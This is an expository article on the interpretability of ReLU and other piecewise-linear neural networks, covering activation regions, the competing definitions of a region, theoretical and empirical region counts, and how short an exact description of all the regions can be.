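# Interpretability of piecewise-linear neural networks and short descriptions of their activation regions

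## Piecewise-linear networks, activation patterns and regions

A piecewise-linear neural network is built from units that apply functions made of straight pieces. The best-known such unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and on each region it computes an affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain in understandable terms how a trained network gets from input to output, study these regions because together they describe the network exactly in simple pieces. Complexity theorists study how much computing time it takes to count the regions or answer questions about them.

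*Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the first piecewise-linear neuron to the 1940s and the first compact general formula for piecewise-linear functions to 1977. ReLU brought these functions into mainstream deep networks in 2010.

### From units to regions

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the unit's preactivation, z. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z). It is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. A layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs, and a network is a stack of layers in which the outputs of one layer feed the next. The last layer usually takes a weighted sum with no ReLU.

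The activation pattern of an input is the list of zeros and ones that records which units are active for it. Once the pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear remains. Take a network with two hidden layers, with weight matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂ and b₃. Let D₁ be the square matrix that has the first layer's zeros and ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let D₂ be the same for the second layer. For any input x with this pattern, multiplying by D₁ has the same effect as applying ReLU: it keeps the active units' values and sets the rest to zero. The output is therefore

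f(x) = A₃D₂(A₂D₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Everything here except x is constant, so multiplying out gives f(x) = Mx + c, with M = A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁ and c = A₃D₂A₂D₁b₁ + A₃D₂b₂ + b₃. Networks with more layers have the same form, with longer products.

The same substitution yields the boundaries. Under a fixed pattern a, the preactivation of every unit i is also an affine function of the input; call it gᵢ(x). Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, define the activation region of a as the set of inputs that satisfy

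gᵢ(x) > 0 for every unit with aᵢ = 1, and gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every unit with aᵢ = 0

These are exactly the inputs whose pattern is a, as we can show layer by layer. The first layer's preactivations do not depend on the pattern, so its inequalities require each unit to be in the state given by a. When they hold, the first layer's actual outputs match those computed from a, so the second layer's actual preactivations also match the computed ones. The same argument then applies to the second layer and each layer after it.

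An activation region is thus a polyhedron, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, possibly with some of its faces missing. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) point out in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* that the mix of strict and non-strict inequalities keeps the regions from overlapping, and that together the regions fill the input space.

Each first-layer unit divides the input space with one straight cut and is on along one side and off along the other. Many combinations of on and off units never occur. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street gives the example of eight ReLU units on a plane. These have 2⁸ = 256 conceivable patterns, but eight lines cut a plane into at most 37 pieces, so at most 37 patterns cover any area. Units in later layers also make cuts, but these bend. A second-layer cut is straight within each first-layer region and changes direction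 where it crosses into another, because the affine function feeding the unit changes there. The network's output is continuous across these boundaries because max(0, z) is continuous.

### A network with six hidden units

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three ReLU units each, one output and no biases. The first layer's preactivations are x, y and −y. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the first layer's outputs, the second layer's preactivations are −h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₂ and h₃. The network's output is the second layer's first output minus its second plus its third, which gives f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

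In the pattern 110110, the first two units of each layer are active and the third is not. In the first layer, this requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0, and the layer's outputs are then x, y and 0. The second-layer preactivations are therefore −x + y, y and 0, so the pattern also requires −x + y > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. Two of the six inequalities, x > 0 and y > x, imply the other four, so the region is the wedge x > 0, y > x. The output there is (−x + y) − y + 0 = −x. For example, the input (1, 3) lies in the wedge. Its first-layer outputs are 1, 3 and 0, its second-layer outputs are 2, 3 and 0, and the network returns 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, which equals −x.

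The same procedure gives every other pattern. Of the 64 conceivable ones, seven occur.

| Activation pattern | Activation region | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110110 | x > 0, y > x | −x |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |

The first unit of the second layer switches on where y exceeds max(0, x), so its boundary runs along the horizontal axis from the left, then bends at the origin and follows the diagonal y = x upward.

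### Six meanings of "region"

Seven patterns occur, but the network computes only three different formulas on areas of the plane: 0, −x and −y. It has between three and seven regions, depending on the definition of a region. Researchers have used at least six definitions, which Stargalla and colleagues collected and compared on this example.

| Name | What it is | Count in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
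| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension (here, one with area) | 5 |
| Convex region | A full-dimensional piece in a division of the input space into polyhedra that meet face to face, with f affine on each piece; the count is the smallest any such division can reach | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set on which f is affine | 3 |
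| Closed connected region | A largest possible closed, connected, full-dimensional set on which f is affine | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest possible full-dimensional set on which f is affine, connected or not | 3 |

The count drops from seven to five because the patterns 100000 and 000000 occur only on the horizontal axis and so have no area. The next two drops both concern the part of the plane where the output is −y, which the activation regions divide into three pieces. This part is a 225-degree wedge with its vertex at the origin. It is not convex, but a single cut, which can be made in many places, divides it into two convex pieces. If the pieces don't have to be convex, no cut is needed.

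The last three definitions agree here but differ for some other functions. A one-dimensional tent function, flat at zero, rising to a peak, falling and then flat at zero again, has four connected regions but only three affine regions, because the two flat ends share a formula. Open and closed connected regions can also differ, though more subtly. Stargalla and colleagues give an example due to Zanotti, min(y, max(−1, −x), max(3 − 2x, −x)), whose output is −x on two separate areas of the plane and also along the line segment from (1, −1) to (3, −3), which joins them. A closed region may include this segment, so the two areas count as one closed connected region but two open ones.

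For every ReLU network the six counts fall in the same order:

affine ≤ closed connected ≤ open connected ≤ convex ≤ proper activation ≤ activation

Any of these inequalities can be strict, and the gap can be wide. Activation regions and proper activation regions depend on how the network is built, while the other four kinds depend only on the function it computes. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x. As a network, it has two hidden units and three activation regions, but the function has a single region under each of the last four definitions. Adding redundant units of this kind can multiply the activation regions without changing any output. A large number of activation regions is therefore weak evidence that the function is complicated, and a shorter description of it may exist.

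The confusion has caused mistakes. Stargalla and colleagues found that an algorithm Wang published in 2022 does not produce closed connected regions as intended. It merges activation regions, but a closed connected region need not be a union of activation regions. With a small change, the algorithm counts open connected regions instead. Hanin and Rolnick, whose work on typical region counts is often cited, use "activation region" only for full-dimensional regions. Two papers can therefore correctly report different region counts for the same network. The term "linear region" varies most in meaning. In its loosest sense, it means any set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function, and such a set may contain several activation regions.

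### Which networks the theory covers

ReLU is one of several piecewise-linear operations used in neural networks. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, so the diagonal matrices contain that constant in place of zeros. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several affine functions, and max-pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest of several neighbouring values. For these, the pattern has to record which function or value was largest. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) lists all of these, along with convolutions, average pooling and skip connections, as layers covered by a single theory of piecewise-affine functions. *Mad Max* (2018) extends the list to whole architectures, including convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, provided that every operation inside them is piecewise affine.

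That condition excludes most current language models. The usual language model is a transformer, a network that alternates attention layers, which mix information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, goes through the parts of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 that are not linear:

- The feed-forward layers use smooth relatives of ReLU. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies z by a sigmoid of z, and GELU has a similar shape. Neither has a straight stretch anywhere.
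- Attention passes its scores through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one and varies smoothly with its inputs.
- Layer normalisation and its variant RMSNorm divide a vector by a measure of its own size.

These choices are close to standard. The Upstage Solar Team (2026), in the *Solar Open Technical Report*, compared gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and found only one component, SiLU, in all four. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, keep the transformer and RMSNorm, and follow DeepSeek-V3 unless they specify otherwise. A unit with ReLU in its name is not necessarily piecewise linear either. The model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU, which switches on and off as ReLU does but is quadratic when on.

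Two lines of work try to recover linear structure from such models. Golden froze the nonlinear terms of a language model at the values they take for one input and obtained a linear map that reproduces the output for that input with a relative error of about one in a million. The map is accurate at that input but not at nearby ones, whereas each affine function of a ReLU network holds across an entire region. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) studies the limit in which softmax gives all its weight to the highest score. In that limit, attention divides its inputs into polyhedra. Real softmax still gives the highest score the most weight, and its output approaches the limiting one exponentially fast away from the boundaries, but close to a boundary the two can differ substantially. Theorems about the regions of ReLU networks are therefore exact for those networks but at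 most a guide to what to expect from today's language models.

### What a person can read

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) observe in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that, for a network the theory covers, the regions give a complete description of what the network computes. Each entry in that description consists of a pattern, at most one inequality per hidden unit, and an affine function. Each entry is simple in form but can be large. At one late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier they examined, the input has 40,768 coordinates, so the affine function of a single region needs that many coefficients for each output.

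The greater difficulty is that the number of entries can grow exponentially with the number of units. Tao and colleagues note that listing a piecewise-linear function region by region needs impractically many parameters, while a network expresses the same function compactly. The network's weights are thus already a fairly short description of all the regions, but they are also what interpretability researchers started with and could not understand. Black and colleagues, who favour regions as a unit of explanation, concede that regions are much harder to reason about than the directions in activation space that others use.

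Each region is simple, but there may be too many for a person to read one by one. Can all the regions be described in a way that is short enough to read, faithful to the network, and usable for answering people's questions about it? A large number of regions does not rule this out, since a few weights can generate a great many regions. But even with a short description, a reader may have no quick way to find out whether any input leads to a given output.

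## How many regions a network has

### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, every unit's cut through the input space is straight. Mathematicians call such a cut a hyperplane: it is a point on a line, a line in a plane and a plane in three-dimensional space. The number of regions is then the number of pieces into which N hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional input space. Thomas Zaslavsky published the general count in 1975, and Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use it to give the maximum for one layer of N ReLU units:

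C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d)

Here C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N. A network reaches this maximum exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, which in a plane means no two lines are parallel and no three meet at one point. Hyperplanes drawn at random are almost always in general position.

The formula follows from adding the hyperplanes one at a time. The Nth hyperplane is a space of dimension d − 1, and the N − 1 earlier ones cut it into pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so if R(N,d) is the number of regions, then R(N,d) = R(N−1,d) + R(N−1,d−1). This is the rule behind Pascal's triangle, and the sum above satisfies it.

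For 100 units and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051. An activation pattern for this network has 100 binary digits, but identifying one of 5,051 items takes only log₂ 5,051, or about 12.3 bits. The other 88 or so bits are redundant because the geometry of the plane rules out nearly all combinations. A name this short is useful only to someone who also has the rule for turning it back into a pattern, so its length does not measure how long a description of all the regions must be.

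The saving disappears when the input has many dimensions. If N is no larger than d, the sum runs over every binomial coefficient and equals 2^N, so all patterns can occur. For example, each unit could take a different coordinate as input and switch on when that coordinate is positive. Even when N is larger than d, the saving can be tiny. When N = 2d + 1, exactly half of the patterns occur, so naming a region takes one bit less. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so a layer of 1,569 units can have 2^1,568 regions, and naming one takes 1,568 bits.

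The limit on a layer's regions depends on the number of independent directions to which its units respond, which may be smaller than the number of inputs. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a layer of N units whose weight matrix has rank r makes at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,r) regions. A hundred units that take 784 pixels as input but respond to only two linear combinations of them make at most 5,051 regions, the same limit as with two inputs.

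### How depth multiplies regions

A second layer can cut every region that the first layer made, and a third can cut all of the resulting pieces again. The simplest construction in which the number of pieces doubles with each layer is a sawtooth function on the interval from 0 to 1, usually credited to a 2015 paper by Matus Telgarsky. It starts from a tent:

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

T rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. It has two straight pieces and needs two ReLU units. A second layer of two units applies T again, and its weights incorporate the weighted sum 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½) from the first layer. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) goes from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) rises to 1 and falls back to 0. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) returns from 1 to 0, so T(T(x)) rises and falls again. T(T(x)) therefore has two teeth and four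 straight pieces. For instance, an input of 0.3 becomes 0.6 after one layer, 0.8 after two and 0.4 after three.

A network with L layers of two units each can compute a sawtooth function with 2^L linear pieces. Ten layers give 1,024 pieces from 20 units. A single hidden layer of 20 units cuts a line into at most 21 pieces, and a single layer would need 1,023 units to match the ten-layer sawtooth.

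Montúfar and colleagues describe this as folding. The first layer folds the input space so that several parts of it land on top of each other, and whatever the later layers do to the folded space happens in every one of those parts. With more units per layer the folds multiply faster, and with several inputs the network can fold along each coordinate separately. For d inputs and L layers of widths n₁ to n_L, each at least d, they obtain a network with at least

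(⌊n₁/d⌋ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋)^d × [C(n_L,0) + … + C(n_L,d)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first factor counts the folded copies, and the second counts the cuts that the last layer makes in each copy.

In a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, each of the first two layers makes 16² = 256 copies, and the last makes 529 cells in each copy, for a total of 256² × 529 = 34,668,544 regions. A single layer of the same 96 units makes at most 4,657. The deep network has only about 2,250 weights and biases, so its millions of regions cannot vary independently. Montúfar and colleagues describe this as a rigidity that comes from the replication.

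### The most regions a deep network can have

No ReLU network with N units has more than 2^N activation regions, because there are no more patterns than that. Later work narrowed the gap between this limit and the folding construction. Serra and colleagues improved both sides. Their lower bound replaces each ⌊nᵢ/d⌋ in the formula above with ⌊nᵢ/d⌋ + 1, provided every layer has at least 3d units. For their upper bound they used a loss that ReLU units cause. If only k units of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output varies in at most k independent directions there. Later layers can then cut that region no more finely than if the input had k dimensions, and a region where the whole layer is off can never split again. Adding up the possibilities layer by layer, they arrive at

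Σ C(n₁,j₁) × C(n₂,j₂) × … × C(n_L,j_L)

where each j_l runs from 0 up to the smallest of d, n_l and the numbers n_i − j_i for the earlier layers i.

| Network on a plane | Number of regions | Bits to name one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every on/off combination of 96 units | about 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 96 |
| Three layers of 32, upper bound | 148,035,889 | 27.1 |
| Three layers of 32, attainable number | 44,182,609 | 25.4 |
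| One layer of 96, maximum | 4,657 | 12.2 |

The true maximum for three layers of 32 lies between the two middle rows. But with a single input and at least three units in every layer, the maximum is exactly (n₁+1)(n₂+1)…(n_L+1). The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) also identifies one input as the case where the bounds for deep networks meet.

The last column of the table grows far more slowly than the middle one. For a fixed number of inputs d, L layers of n units make at most on the order of n^(Ld) regions, so a name identifying one of them takes about Ld log₂ n bits, compared with Ln digits for the full pattern. Adding layers therefore lengthens a region's name only linearly, even though it makes a complete list of regions exponentially longer.

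Depth can also reduce the number of regions. Serra and colleagues show that when the input has at least as many dimensions as the network has units, a single layer can make more regions than the same units split into several equal layers. The single layer can reach all 2^N activation patterns of its N units, while a deep network loses some wherever most units in an early layer are off. The order of the layers also matters. For 22 units taking MNIST images as input, a first layer of 21 units and a second of one gives an upper bound of 4,194,303 regions. With the single unit first, the bound falls to 23, because everything after that unit depends on one number. Two layers of 11 have a bound of 2,449,868.

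Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, extend the bounds to any piecewise-linear operation, including leaky ReLU, maxout and units that sort their inputs. They count convex regions rather than activation regions. If every unit's function has κ such regions and every layer has W outputs, with W at least d, the network has at most (κW)^(Ld) convex regions. This bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width and the complexity of each unit. For ReLU, it is looser than the bound of Serra and colleagues because it ignores the directions lost when units switch off.

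### The typical network

All of these maxima depend on weights that somebody chose for the purpose. Networks in practice start from random weights and change them by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the error on training examples. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved a bound on the average number of activation regions in a network with random weights and biases. The theorem covers feed-forward ReLU networks with one output and no weights in common between units, under four conditions:

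1. The weights together have a probability density, so no exact setting has a positive chance of occurring.
2. Any group of biases also has a density once the weights and the other biases are fixed.
3. Gradients are moderate. For every unit, every input and every m ≥ 1, the average of the m-th power of the length of the preactivation's gradient is at most C_grad^m, for some constant C_grad.
4. Biases are spread out. Given all the other parameters, the joint density of any k biases is nowhere above C_bias^k, for some constant C_bias.

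There is then a constant T, which depends on C_grad and C_bias, such that in every sufficiently large cube the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)^d / d! if N ≥ d, and 2^N if N ≤ d

Depth appears nowhere in the formula except through the constants.

In a network with one input, a new region can begin only where some unit crosses its threshold. To cross it many times, the unit's preactivation must oscillate around it. A random threshold will rarely fall within a narrow band of oscillation, so many crossings are likely only if the preactivation swings over a wide range, which requires steep slopes. Each unit's expected number of crossings per unit length is at most C_grad × C_bias, whatever its layer, so the bound on the total is proportional to the number of units, N. With d inputs, the corners of regions lie where d units cross their thresholds at once. There are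 C(N,d) ways to choose those units, which is roughly N^d/d! when N is much larger than d. This is also the leading term of the hyperplane count for a single layer.

The bound does not limit the sawtooth, because the sawtooth's slopes double with every layer and its thresholds are set exactly where the folds require. Goujon and colleagues derive a formula that makes the effect of slope explicit. Suppose each random layer, of width W, stretches distances by a factor of at most D on average. The expected number of boundaries per unit of length along any path through the input space is then at most a constant times W(1 + D + D² + … + D^(L−1)). With D = 1, this is proportional to WL, the total number of units. With D = 2, the slope of the tent, it is proportional to W(2^L − 1), which grows exponentially with depth. Standard initialisation scales the weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink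 much from layer to layer, which keeps D near 1.

Montúfar and colleagues point out that networks with exponentially many regions have a nonzero probability, because regions have positive volume and a small enough change to the weights destroys none of them. Hanin and Rolnick argue compatibly in their companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), that the permissible change is very small. They say a slight random perturbation of a network with nearly the maximum number of regions removes most of them. A 2025 paper by Milkert, Hyde and Laine is about forcing networks to have exponentially many regions at initialisation and during training.

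### Counts in trained networks

The theorem allows weights to depend on one another, so it formally covers trained networks too. But Hanin and Rolnick note that nothing forces C_grad and C_bias to stay bounded during training, so they ran several experiments to test whether the same region counts hold for trained networks. They predicted N^d/d! regions over the whole input space, based on a heuristic argument that each unit adds about as many regions in a deep layer as in a shallow one. The theorem alone would permit many more, because they drew the initial biases from a normal distribution with a variance of one millionth, which makes C_bias about 400.

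Networks of several shapes were trained on MNIST for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and their regions were counted on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts began near N²/2, dipped slightly and then recovered, but never grew exponentially.

They then trained networks to memorise arbitrary labels, a task that would benefit from more regions. They trained a network with three layers of 32 units on MNIST with some of the labels replaced by random ones, and counted regions along lines through the image space. The predicted count was 96, the number of units. The count rose slightly with more memorisation, but never by more than a small constant factor. They also trained the same architecture to memorise random labels for random points on a plane, where the predicted count was 96²/2 = 4,608. The count again rose somewhat with the number of points, until the task became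 too hard and training failed. Changing the learning rate or the initial weight scale made little difference.

In that last test the input was two-dimensional, so Hanin and Rolnick counted every region. In the MNIST tests they counted only the regions that a line or plane crosses, which can be a tiny fraction of the total. For a single layer of 96 units with 784 input pixels, the exact counts from the hyperplane formula are 4,657 regions on a typical plane and 2^96 in the full space. A count near N²/2 on a plane is therefore not evidence that the whole network has few regions.

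Serra and colleagues counted regions over the whole range of MNIST images, with every pixel between 0 and 1. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. One such variable records whether each unit is on or off, and each combination of these variables that satisfies the constraints corresponds to a region. The method was practical only for very small networks, so they used two hidden layers with 22 units in total and trained ten networks for each way of dividing the units between the layers. The counts followed the pattern of the upper bound, with fewer regions when the narrower layer came first. Where neither layer was very narrow, networks with more regions tended to make fewer errors.

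For larger networks, Serra and Ramalingam's *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) replaces the exact count with a probabilistic lower bound. The method adds random parity conditions on the activation pattern, each of which rules out about half of the remaining patterns. The number of conditions that can be added before no patterns remain indicates how many there were originally. This is orders of magnitude faster than exact counting when there are many regions. The paper also tightens the upper bound for a particular network by identifying stable units, those that stay on or stay off for every permitted input and so contribute less to the count.

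Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent counts in *Expressivity Saturation*. They returned to three layers of 32 units and random labels on a plane, and enumerated every region that meets the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after 10,000 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 |
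| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 |

Qi and colleagues use the number of randomly labelled points as a stand-in for the complexity of a task. From 500 points upward, the network has fewer regions as the number of points grows, which they call expressivity saturation. But random labels have no structure to learn, and with 10,000 points the network, which has only about 2,250 weights and biases, did not form a useful boundary between the classes. Its 68 regions are better explained by failed training than by a compact solution to a hard problem.

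The size of the drop also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, changing only the optimiser from Adam to plain stochastic gradient descent left 962 regions instead of 452. Qi and colleagues still class that as a collapse, although it is only a sixth below the starting count. Hanin and Rolnick had used the same architecture on 5,000 random points, with larger training batches, and reported no comparable collapse. So the fall in the lower half of the table has not yet been shown to hold for hard tasks in general. The upper half is consistent with the earlier results. The highest count in the square, 4,341 regions after 30,000 epochs with 500 points, was still below 4,608 and far below the 44 million that the architecture can reach.

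With three inputs, networks of the same shape started with about 12,657 regions in the cube. After 100 epochs, they had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. Networks with three layers of 16 units started with 868 regions, so doubling the number of units multiplied the initial count by almost 15. Growth proportional to N³ would have multiplied it by eight. This comparison is not a clean test of the rule, because a cube of fixed size contains a varying share of all the regions, but it is a reason to treat N^d/d! as a rough guide for small networks.

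Qi and colleagues also measured how far training falls short of the best construction. They trained three-layer networks to reproduce functions of one variable with a known number of straight pieces, to within 0.02 everywhere. By the product formula for one input, these networks need at least five units to produce 16 pieces, but the smallest that succeeded had 144. No network succeeded for 24 or 32 pieces, even with 192 units.

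Other studies have also found moderate numbers of regions. According to Qi and colleagues, Cohan and co-workers (2022) saw only modest growth in the density of regions during reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, and Zhang and Wu (2020) found that different training techniques produced quite different regions at similar accuracy. Gamba and co-workers (2022) caution that counting regions can mislead in large networks, because their density may not reflect how nonlinear the function effectively is.

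### Inputs with hundreds or thousands of dimensions

These exact counts cover networks of at most a few hundred units in one, two or three dimensions, or tiny networks with many inputs. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and many thousands of units, and the theorem leaves most of the question open for networks of that size.

If the network has no more units than inputs, the theorem's bound is 2^N, which was already known. With somewhat more units, the theorem still doesn't improve on 2^N. For T = 1 and a box of volume one, such as all 784-pixel images with pixel values between 0 and 1, its bound is N^d/d!, which stays above 2^N until the network has about 2,400 units, roughly three times the number of inputs. For T = 10, the bound stays above 2^N until the network has about 6,000 units.

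Past that point the bound excludes most patterns, but it still allows far too many regions to go through one at a time. For 10,000 units and 784 inputs with T = 1, it allows about 2^4,000 regions, so naming one would take about 4,000 bits instead of 10,000.

The bound also applies to the average over random networks, not to each network. Since a count cannot be negative, at most one network in a hundred can have more than 100 times the average number of regions, but a particular trained network could be among those exceptions. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth affects how much the count varies between networks even if it hardly affects the mean. They expect similar results for convolutional networks, whose units share weights, and for residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. They did not verify the technical details for either type.

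Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so they might fall in far fewer regions than the network has in total. The 60,000 training images of MNIST can occupy at most 60,000 regions, which 16 bits are enough to tell apart. But a new image may fall outside all of these regions. The theorem gives the average for a whole cube of inputs, most of which look like noise.

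## How short a description of all the regions can be

It is tempting to conclude from these counts that no short description of all the regions can exist. The reasoning has three steps:

1. A network can have exponentially many regions.
2. An exactly faithful description must settle, for every region, where it lies and which affine function the network computes on it.
3. Each region takes up some space in the description, so the description is exponentially long.

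The last step of the argument holds only for explicit lists, which need an entry for each region. A description can instead give a rule from which a reader can work out any region on demand. The network's weights and biases are such a rule. For example, "apply T ten times" describes all 1,024 pieces of the ten-layer sawtooth.

### 784 inputs, 32 hidden units, 10 outputs

A network for MNIST images might have 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Hidden unit i has a vector wᵢ of 784 incoming weights, a bias bᵢ and a vector vᵢ of 10 outgoing weights. The output layer adds a vector u of 10 biases. The network therefore has 32 × (784 + 1 + 10) + 10 = 25,450 parameters.

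Let S be the set of units that are active in some region. The output there is

f(x) = u + the sum over i in S of (wᵢ·x + bᵢ)vᵢ

This is an affine function with 7,840 coefficients and 10 constants, or 7,850 numbers. If the 32 weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, all 2³² = 4,294,967,296 activation patterns occur. Random weight vectors almost always meet this condition. Linear independence also makes all the affine functions different, as long as every unit has a nonzero outgoing weight. The function then has about 4.3 billion regions under all six definitions, so the large number does not come from redundant units.

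Writing out the affine functions alone would take 33.7 trillion numbers, or about 135 terabytes at 32 bits each. The parameters take 102 kilobytes and are enough to describe every region and its function, because the same 32 hyperplanes bound all the regions and every affine function is a sum of some of the same 32 terms. A reader can find one region's function by computing and adding the terms of its active units, which takes at most about 250,000 multiplications.

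### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and then stops. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that is the same for all objects, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other.

The object here is the complete region map: every activation pattern that occurs, with its inequalities and its affine function. If the parameters have finite precision, all the numbers in the map are exact fractions and the map is finite. A program that prints it can contain the parameters and a short piece of code. The code goes through the patterns one by one, checks whether any input satisfies the inequalities, and if so multiplies out the affine function. With p bits per parameter, this gives an upper bound for the example:

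Kolmogorov complexity ≤ 25,450p + c

Here c is the length of the code, which does not depend on the parameter values. At 32 bits per parameter, the bound is 814,400 + c bits. The bound grows with the number of parameters, regardless of how many regions they generate.

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time. This program would have to work through 4.3 billion patterns, and for a network with hundreds of units it would never finish in practice. The bound therefore applies only to the length of a description, not to the time needed to get an answer from it.

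### A lower bound by counting

For most weight settings, no other program can be much shorter. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs with fewer than k bits, and each prints at most one region map. So if many weight settings give different maps, only a small share of them can have short programs.

Different settings of the weights and biases can give the same function. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. So does rescaling, which multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) reports from earlier work that these are the only such changes for networks with one hidden layer, apart from exceptional settings.

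Suppose each parameter of the example network can take 2³² values. The 32 hidden units can be ordered in 32! ways, or about 2¹¹⁸. Each unit can be rescaled in at most 2³² ways, because the new value of any one of its nonzero weights determines the scaling factor. So at most 2¹¹⁸ × 2^(32×32) = 2^1,142 parameter settings give the same function, ignoring a negligible share of exceptional settings.

Fewer than 2^813,248 maps have a program shorter than 813,248 bits. Fewer than 2^814,390 of the 2^814,400 parameter settings produce these maps, which is less than one in a thousand. For every other setting, storing the parameters directly takes at most 1,152 bits (about 0.14 per cent) more than the shortest possible description, plus the fixed code.

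The bound applies to any notation that a fixed program can turn into the region map, including formulas, diagrams and precisely worded English. 813,248 bits are about 245,000 decimal digits, which would fill about 80 closely printed pages. This is tiny compared with 33.7 trillion numbers, but it is a lot for a person to read, even though the network is very small. The bound covers only exactly faithful descriptions, and a description that may contain errors can be shorter.

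### Recovering the weights from the regions

The counting argument works because the region map nearly determines the weights. In the example network, a hyperplane in 784 dimensions has 784 free numbers, so the positions of the 32 hyperplanes supply 32 × 784 = 25,088. Crossing a hyperplane changes the slope of each of the 10 outputs, which supplies another 320 numbers, and the output biases supply 10. The total is 25,418, which is 32 fewer than the number of parameters because each hidden unit has one free scaling factor. The affine function of any single region then determines on which side of its hyperplane each of the 32 units is active.

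In deeper networks, a unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, as Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. Where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the unit in the later layer, and if neither bends, both units are in the same layer. The amount of bending depends on the weight between the two units. One can therefore work out the number of layers, their widths, and the weights and biases of every hidden layer from the boundaries alone, up to reordering and rescaling.

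The theorem has two main conditions. The affine function must change at every boundary, and the boundaries of every two connected units must cross somewhere. Among networks that meet these conditions, the theorem still excludes an exceptional set with zero volume. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) adds two qualifications. The theorem guarantees uniqueness only among networks that meet its conditions, so a network that violates them might compute the same function. The boundaries also do not always determine on which side the units of the last hidden layer are active, but for almost all weights the affine functions do, as in the example.

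Rolnick and Körding also turned the theorem into an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs. It searches along random lines for points where the slope changes and fits a hyperplane around each point. If the whole hyperplane is a boundary, it belongs to a first-layer unit. For later layers, the algorithm follows each boundary to its crossings with boundaries it already knows and measures the bends. The tests used small networks, some untrained, some trained on MNIST and some trained to memorise 1,000 random points. The algorithm recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two or more hidden layers. In networks with two, it also recovered the second layer very accurately, although it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because the weight between two units that are never active together has no effect on the output.

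### Hidden redundancies

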